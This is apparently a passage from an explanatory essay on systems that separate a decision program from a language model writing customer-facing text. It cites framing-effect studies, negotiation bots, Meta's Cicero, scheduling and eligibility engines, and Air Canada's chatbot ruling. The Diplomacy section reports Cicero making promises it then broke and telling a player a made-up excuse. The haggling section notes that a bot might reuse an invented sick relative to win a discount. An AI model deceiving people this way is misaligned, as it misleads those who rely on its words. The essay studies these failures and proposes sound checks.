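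The lender can control how it words its questions to the model, but not how applicants write. It can ask "Is the rental income regular, irregular or unclear?" instead of "Is the rental income irregular?", and ask the same question about every applicant.

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the description of the case instead. The researchers rewrote moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts of duty to stress certain values, more immediate or distant consequences, or vivid details. Three small models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average. But paraphrases with no slant also changed about 18% of decisions, based on an average of the paper's results. Stressing values had the largest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, while vivid details had no more effect than a paraphrase.

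Some of these rewrites arguably change the facts, such as one that turns a post with a harmful ideology into "a contested idea raising an open debate". The result for plain paraphrases may therefore be more useful to a lender. With models this small, two applicants in the same position could get different labels just because they worded things differently.

Emotion in a message can also affect a model's answers. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary test questions. The original Llama's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. On other tests the remarks made little difference or helped. A lender could reduce this risk by asking for facts in separate form fields, where applicants have less reason to describe how they feel.

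### More information and standard forms

A model that reads a whole application might be less sensitive to the wording of one sentence because it has more information. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with problems like the one about the disease and the 600 people. Before choosing between a safe option and a gamble, a model could read up to four cards about things like cost, timing and reliability. The table gives the framing gap, which is how many percentage points more often models chose the safe option when the text described gains than when it described losses.

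| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The cards reduced the gap in nearly every case, but GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to the frame with four cards than with none. In the other models, the smaller gap may only partly reflect reduced sensitivity to the frame. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, which gave models a new reason to choose the safe option whatever the frame.

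Putting the probabilities in a standard form worked better. Zhang and colleagues tried it with three models and 32 of their situations, rewriting each prompt to state the chances of both success and failure. The share of answers that changed with the frame fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a model answered an identical prompt twice. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and ignore the frame helped much less. It left 22.8% of answers changing with the frame, a partial fix like the instruction in the poker experiment.

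The researchers knew the probabilities in advance, whereas a lender would first have to find them in the applicant's text. If a model extracts them, the text's framing may influence that step too. A form that asks how many months the lodger paid on time and how many months late avoids this, because the program can then use the same wording for everyone. The result also concerns only consistency, and a model that always labels the lodger's rent irregular is consistent even if it is wrong every time.

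### Whether better reasoning removes the effect

The best evidence that capability helps comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely unaffected by whether the text described gains or losses and by which option came first. They usually chose the option with the higher average payoff. Conversational models were much more sensitive to both, and the gain or loss wording affected them more than it affected the 360 people who took the same test. Training in mathematical reasoning was probably the main difference, based on the paper's comparison of related open models.

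Even the reasoning models were not completely stable. When Ge and colleagues described some gambles by listing past results instead of stating the probabilities, all the models chose the option with the higher average payoff less often. The drop was moderate for leading reasoning models and sharp for most of the open ones. A lender's input often looks like such a list, since a bank statement records individual payments but not the probability of the next one.

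Other findings conflict more directly. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that reasoning models were no less biased than closely related models without reasoning training, and that longer deliberation did not reliably reduce bias. The framing effects it found tended to run in the opposite direction to those in people, so a test for only human-like mistakes could miss them. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, close to the average for all seven models.

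Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found largely insensitive to frames, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. Their gambles had payoffs and probabilities, and a model that calculates the average payoff gets the same answer under either frame. Most situations in the advice study couldn't be solved by calculation. For example, a 60% chance that a treatment will work doesn't determine whether someone should have it, and a model can reason at length without finding anything that overrides its first impression.

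Size and newer training seem to help with classification. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters got every answer right in 4.8% of cases, compared with 31.1% for the one with 70 billion. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and may be more consistent. A lender can check by rewriting a few hundred old applications in the opposite frame, then comparing how many fields change with how many change when the model reads the same text twice.

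In a system with a separate decision program, though, the program already does the calculations that reasoning models handle consistently. The model still has to answer questions such as whether an income is regular, which are more like the questions in the advice study than the gambles. The lender can make these questions easier by defining its terms. If "regular" means paid on time in at least eight of the last ten months, the model only has to find the number of late payments, and the program can decide whether the rent counts.

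## Systems built with the split: gains and failures

Clear definitions leave a model less to decide, but testing one component does not show how a program and a model behave together. Researchers and companies have built combined systems for haggling, board games, scheduling, legal eligibility and industrial logs. Most measured whether the decisions got better, but hardly any measured how the wording affected readers.

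### Haggling in fewer than ten moves

PAULINE, the Yale program that slanted its accounts of a protest, chose content and wording together. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, did the opposite in a program that haggles over second-hand goods. They took 1,402 advertisements from the website Craigslist, paid people to bargain over the items, and collected 6,682 conversations. Their program handled each turn in three steps:

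1. Rules reduced the other side's message to a short code, called a dialogue act. "I am willing to pay $15" became propose(price=15).
2. A manager chose the act for the reply, such as propose(price=50). It had the earlier acts and the details of the item, but not the words of the conversation.
3. A generator searched the human conversations for a sentence with the same kind of act and a similar context, then put in the new price.

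The design used fewer than ten kinds of act. The researchers compared it with a model that learned to produce words directly. They trained some versions to imitate people and others by trial and error, with a reward for good prices. In the table, a deal is worth 1 at the program's own target price and 0 halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target.

| Who bargained | Average value of a deal | Conversations ending in a deal | How human it seemed (1 to 5) |
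|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.07 | 91% | 4.3 |
| Words, imitating people | −0.32 | 75% | 3.0 |
| Acts, imitating people | 0.06 | 84% | 3.3 |
| Acts, with handwritten price rules | 0.23 | 75% | 3.6 |
| Words, rewarded for good prices | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 |
| Acts, rewarded for good prices | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 |

Among the programs that imitated people, choosing acts first led to better prices and more deals. The handwritten rules, which split the difference and refused any offer below a limit, improved prices further. The two rewarded programs refused to budge, which annoyed people, so they made few deals. (Their scores of 1.00 must leave out the failed conversations.)

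The separation also helped keep the language from degrading. After the researchers rewarded the word-based model for good prices, three sentences made up 81.6% of its output. The act-based program still sounded fairly normal, partly because the reward changed only its manager, while its generator kept reusing sentences that people had written.

But the acts left a lot out. In one of the human conversations, a seller asks $245 for a television and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The act for this message is counter(245). The buyer asks for $225 with delivery, the seller agrees, and the last two acts are offer(225) and accept. This record is incomplete because it omits the seller's promise to deliver.

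He and colleagues intended the acts as a rough outline and left the rest to the generator. They had also encouraged the people bargaining to embellish, so the program could draw on sentences in which a person claimed to have just installed a new lamp in the television or asked for a lower price because their mother was very sick. If the program reused the second sentence, it would be inventing a sick relative to get a discount, but its record would show only a price. The researchers scored prices, deals and how human the programs seemed, so their results don't measure how often this happened or how much it helped.

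### Planned moves and unplanned promises

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then submit their moves at the same time. They compete for supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, and are free to break their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a player built by Meta. A planning program chose its moves, and a fairly small language model wrote its messages.

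Before each message, the planner predicted what every player would do and chose a move for Cicero. It also picked whichever of the recipient's likely moves would help Cicero most. The language model received both moves and wrote a message to fit them. For example, if the plan was for Italy to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message might ask Austria for support there.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Experts also rated unfiltered messages from 126 situations. When the model received the planned moves, 93% of its messages were consistent with them, compared with 83% when it received only the state of the board and 76% when it received neither. Providing the planned moves therefore helped a lot, but about one message in 14 still departed from them. According to Meta, Cicero generated several candidates for each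 message and filtered them to remove nonsense, keep them consistent with the plan and "maximize value".

That last filter is a deliberate version of picking the best-looking wording. It makes sense for a player trying to win, but a lender that filtered letters by their value to the lender would deliberately give up neutrality. Bakhtin and colleagues also considered having the planner set the tone of each message, but they left tone to the language model because it is harder to label in human messages and harder for a planner to choose.

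Meta had wanted Cicero to be largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and found several cases where it was not:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection against any such invasion, and told Germany it was ready to attack once England believed the promise.
- It agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
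- After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The mention of a girlfriend is clearly a failure of completeness, since no planned move corresponds to it. The broken agreement about the zone probably has a different cause. Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it acted on the latest one. A promise could therefore match the recorded plan when Cicero sent it and be false a few minutes later. Checking each message against the current plan cannot prevent this. The system would have to store the promise and limit the planner to moves that keep it.

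The promise to England is harder to explain. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before making the promise. But the plan consisted of moves, and "I will defend you if anyone invades" is a conditional pledge, so the language model may have added it. That would be another failure of completeness. Park and colleagues call the behaviour deception either way, because they define deception by what a system does, not by whether it has intentions.

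A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), found Cicero more honest than the people it played. Across its 24 games, humans played 69 of the seats and Cicero played the other 99. The study used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compared them with the moves that followed.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
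| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues chose striking examples and did not compare Cicero's rate of deception with people's. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured rates, but their software could detect only broken promises about particular moves, which are the promises the planner controlled best. It couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, and only about half the cases it flagged were real. Cicero may well have kept its promises about moves more often than people did while making other promises that no part of the system tracked.

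Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages seem to have contributed little. In 180 separate games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three of them could send messages. Those three did best when limited to messages about game actions, which gained them about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, with an interval from 0.5 fewer to 0.9 more. By comparison, starting as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres.

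This result is only partly reassuring. Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, and its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, was smaller than the small models in the warmth experiments. The games show that a strong planner can win with a weak persuader, but they didn't test what a strong persuader would add to the same planner.

### Deciding when to ask

Customer-service systems make a simpler decision many times a day, which is whether they know enough to act. Sun tested this with requests to schedule a meeting. The assistant needed a date, a start time, a length and the names of those attending, and up to all four could be missing. In one version, a prompt told a small IBM model to choose between asking a question and booking the meeting. In the other, the model only marked which fields the user had supplied, and a fixed rule made the choice:

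- if the last attempt at booking failed, ask;
- otherwise, if all four fields are known, book;
- otherwise, ask about everything that is missing.

| Fields missing | Success with a prompt | Success with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |

Each situation had only ten runs and another model played the user, but the gap is too large to be chance. A second experiment suggests why prompting failed. The model had to decide whether the passages it had found were enough to answer a question or it should search again. On questions that needed another search, the prompted model succeeded about one time in eight, compared with almost nine in ten when a rule acted on the model's own estimate of whether the passages were sufficient. In 64% of its failures, the prompted model wrote that the answer was missing but stopped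 searching. The poker-playing model that ignored its own rule made the same kind of mistake.

Stronger models will probably narrow these gaps, as Sun accepts. The split's more durable benefit is that it makes faults easier to locate. The calendar assistant that asked the wrong question used Meta's LLaMA 3 in place of the IBM model, and it succeeded in only half the runs where the user had left out the length of the meeting. The rule correctly called for a question about the length, but the model wrote one about the date and time, so the text failed on fidelity. Sun changed one instruction, telling the model to ask only about the listed fields, and success in this case rose to 100%.

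A model can fail to follow an instruction. With only four fields, a developer could write four questions in advance and have the program pick the right ones, which would make the fault impossible.

The repair did not fix another failure. When a user wrote "Schedule a meeting with the usual team", LLaMA 3 marked the attendees as known and put "the usual team" in the calendar as if it were a name. The rule then gave the right result for a wrong record, as a lender's program would if a model mislabelled an applicant's rent.

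### Programs that apply the rules and models that write them

Some decisions have too many exceptions for a three-line rule. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe an eligibility engine that their company, Aethis, built for areas such as immigration and insurance. Language models translate the law into logical rules. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions hold, then applies the rules to each case.

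One of their test laws, which they invented, concerns spacecraft crews. Let A mean that a pilot has a licence and at least 500 flying hours, B that the pilot is 60 or older, C that the mission is orbital, and D that the pilot has at least 1,000 hours. A pilot is ready to fly if

A or (B and not C) or D.

A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence fails A and B but meets D, so the answer is yes. Claude Opus 4.6 got this case right once in three attempts, while GPT-5.4 got it right every time. Prompting a model to consider every exemption reduced its wrongful refusals from 7 to 4 out of 68, but added 20 wrongful approvals.

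The models' mistakes also changed without notice. Opus 4.6 got about 10% of the spacecraft cases wrong in March 2026 but only 1.5% in April, although its name had not changed. A lender could not have predicted this improvement, and the next change might be for the worse, whereas a fixed set of rules gives the same answers until somebody edits it.

The engine's perfect score on the company's own 225 cases is weak evidence, because the same formal rules defined the right answers. In a better test, a model first had to extract the facts from 949 questions in LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks. The engine answered 94.8% of them correctly. It was wrong in 3% of cases that combined several conditions and 5.4% of cases with a single condition, where the answer depends almost entirely on how the model reads the question. The engine's advantage over a model working alone also seemed to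 shrink as models improved. On questions about hearsay evidence, it added 13.8 percentage points to the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 3.2 to that of the stronger Opus 4.7, though there were just 94 questions.

In this design the solver decides each case, but the model writes the rule it applies, which is a much larger decision. If the model misread a lender's policy as requiring 18 months in a job instead of 12, the program would refuse every applicant in between and keep a tidy record of each refusal. Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that the engine applies the rules correctly. Their main safeguard is a set of cases with known answers, written by experts, which every new rule has to pass. This is much easier than checking a million separate judgements, but it works only if the experts think of the cases that matter. In the company's immigration pilot, solicitors review the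 engine's results and make the decisions. The study did not test any letters to applicants, so it provides no evidence on wording.

*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker kind of separation. The model read a company's policy and a customer's request, then chose one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, passing the case to a person or refusing. In one version, it wrote out the action as a structured object. In another, the software restricted its output to one of seven symbols, so the choice contained no wording.

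On 300 cases with unfamiliar policies, the model chose correctly 70.7% of the time when it answered immediately, whether it gave a structured object or a single symbol. When it could reason first, accuracy rose to 85.3% for the structured object and 88.0% for the single symbol. The difference between the two forms could be due to chance, but the gain from reasoning was too large for that. Han and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of form by keeping the reasoning the same, but failed because asking for a different form of answer changed the length of the reasoning by a factor of 3.4. In the explanation experiments, too, an instruction about the output affected the reasoning that led to it.

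Restricting a model's output to a single symbol separates the decision from the text and leaves no room for flattery, promises or slant, but the model still makes the decision. The restriction also makes decisions easy to log and count. For instance, when the same model was restarted several times on familiar policies, the version that reasoned and wrote a structured object changed 3% of its actions between restarts, while the version that gave one symbol immediately changed 0.29%. In a million loan applications, those rates would mean about 30,000 and 2,900 different outcomes. The single-symbol version was no less accurate on these familiar policies, but on unfamiliar ones it would have lost the 17 points that reasoning added.

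The researchers marked the test with a hidden program that computed the right action in each case from a list of facts, such as whether the request was prohibited or a required detail was missing. Once somebody had written down the facts and rules, the decision needed no language model. The hard part for the model was finding those facts in ordinary text.

### Values the model cannot overwrite

A model can also damage a record by copying it badly. Microsoft's system for summarising industrial shift logs began as a single prompt that asked for the whole summary. Every output was in a valid format, but none had content in every required section. If the list of unfinished tasks was missing, the next shift could not have told whether there were no unfinished tasks or the model had left them out.

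In the rebuilt system, software copies existing values from the log, and the model only sorts and classifies the entries. If the model returns a different value, such as a new severity level, the merge step keeps the original and records the discrepancy. These records give the developers a running count of how often the model's output alters a fact.

The new design raised the share of summaries with all their sections from 0% to 47%. The remaining failures all came from shifts in which the operator had recorded no conditions. Microsoft's engineers then made the program note what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 100%. The test covered only 15 artificial logs, and a summary with every section can still have an entry in the wrong one. The changes also require two calls to a model instead of one.

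A lender could use both ideas. If a program writes the outcome, reasons and figures into the letter, the model can't drop the second reason for a refusal. Recording "no proof of rental income received" is better than leaving the field empty, because a model might fill the gap with a guess or an accusation. Neither step controls the sentences the model writes around those facts.

### What a wrong sentence cost Air Canada

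Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares, in a reply that linked to the page with the correct policy. The airline argued that he could have read that page. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the correct page did not excuse the chatbot's error, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website more reliable than another, or to check one against the other.

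The tribunal also called it "a remarkable submission" for the airline to deny liability for what its own chatbot told customers.

Moffatt's claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which does not require a promise. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers reasonable care, that it carelessly gave wrong information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. A loan applicant might make a similar argument after turning down another loan because a letter wrongly stated that approval was certain, whether or not the letter used the word "promise".

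In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Nobody at the airline seems to have noticed the error until a customer complained. The chatbot's reply failed the completeness test, and software could have caught the failure by comparing the reply with the policy page.

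### Remedies and their costs

Developers have five main ways to prevent failures like these.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Stiff letters, and no reply to unexpected questions | All three tests, if the author writes them well |
| Approved phrases | Staff must write and review every phrase | Fidelity and completeness, but neutrality only if the model cannot choose among them |
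| Fixed order of reasons | Some awkward letters | Neutrality, by limiting emphasis |
| Checking the text against the record | Extra computing, and some good letters rejected | Fidelity and completeness |
| Human sign-off | Staff time and delay | Completeness and obvious failures of fidelity |

A template system doesn't need a separate letter for every case. A lender that has ten possible reasons for refusal and gives up to four per letter would need 385 complete letters to cover every combination. If a program inserts one prewritten sentence per reason, ten sentences are enough. The result reads like a list, which is a minor drawback in a refusal letter. Templates are a bigger problem in conversation, where an applicant who asks whether a sister could guarantee the loan may get a reply that doesn't answer the question, and a member of staff then has to deal with it.

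Approved phrases offer a compromise, because a person can check each one for unintended promises. They protect neutrality less than one might expect. Suppose a letter has five sentences and the model can choose among three approved versions of each, giving 243 possible letters. Suppose also that the versions' effects are independent and that whole letters have the same 2-point spread as in the earlier table. Each sentence then has a spread of 2/√5 = 0.89 points, and the best of three versions is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A writer with r = 0.8 would gain

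5 × 0.8 × 0.89 × 0.85 = 3.0 points.

That is more than half the 5.2 points available from 1,000 free wordings, even though a person approved every sentence. The lender can easily remove this influence by having the program either always use the same version or pick one at random. Choosing at random also lets the lender see which versions change what applicants do.

A fixed order of reasons is very easy to program. The lender might always put the outcome first, then the reasons from most to least serious, then the right to a review. The program needs a definition of "most serious", such as how far the applicant was from the limit, or the model will end up choosing the order itself. The fixed order will sometimes produce clumsy sentences of the kind Danlos described. The model can also still give one reason three sentences and another only a few words, so a length limit for each part is useful.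 Standard forms for probabilities, such as giving both the successes and the failures, similarly limit the model's choice in how it presents numbers.

When a model writes letters freely, the most useful remedy is to check the text against the record. Suppose 2% of letters contain a promise that is not in the record, and the checker catches 90% of these but also rejects 5% of good letters. Out of a million letters, it would stop 18,000 bad ones, let 2,000 through, and reject 49,000 good ones, whose recipients would get a template instead. Sending a template does little harm, but 2,000 unauthorised promises could be expensive, and the checker will tend to miss the subtle ones.

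When the checker rejects a letter, many developers would have the model try again until one passes. But if the model tends to write a certain kind of promise, repeated attempts will eventually produce a version that the checker doesn't detect. Switching to a template after the first or second rejection avoids most of this problem.

Human sign-off is the most expensive remedy. At two minutes a letter, a million letters would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 people working full-time for a year. A lender could have people read only the letters that matter most or that the checker flags as doubtful. A reviewer can recognise an unauthorised promise or a missing reason, particularly when comparing the letter with the record. Slant is much harder to spot, because each letter may look reasonable on its own and the reviewer never sees how applicants respond. People are not good at detecting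 deception even when they expect it. In the Diplomacy games, players suspected 162 messages from other people of being lies, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies.

A model's text can also influence the person reviewing it, which matters most when that person makes the final decision. Google's g-AMIE, a medical interviewer from 2025, has to take a patient's history without giving individual advice, which it leaves to a doctor. The ban on advice helps keep the history complete, but the interviewer still chooses its questions. "Has anyone checked your heart?" suggests urgency, while a patient asked "Have you been managing all right at home?" might conclude that the problem can wait and put off treatment, though neither question gives advice. The interviewer's summary can also influence the doctor, who may give more weight to whichever symptom comes first. Reading the patient's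 own answers before the summary reduces this influence but takes up some of the time the interviewer was supposed to save.
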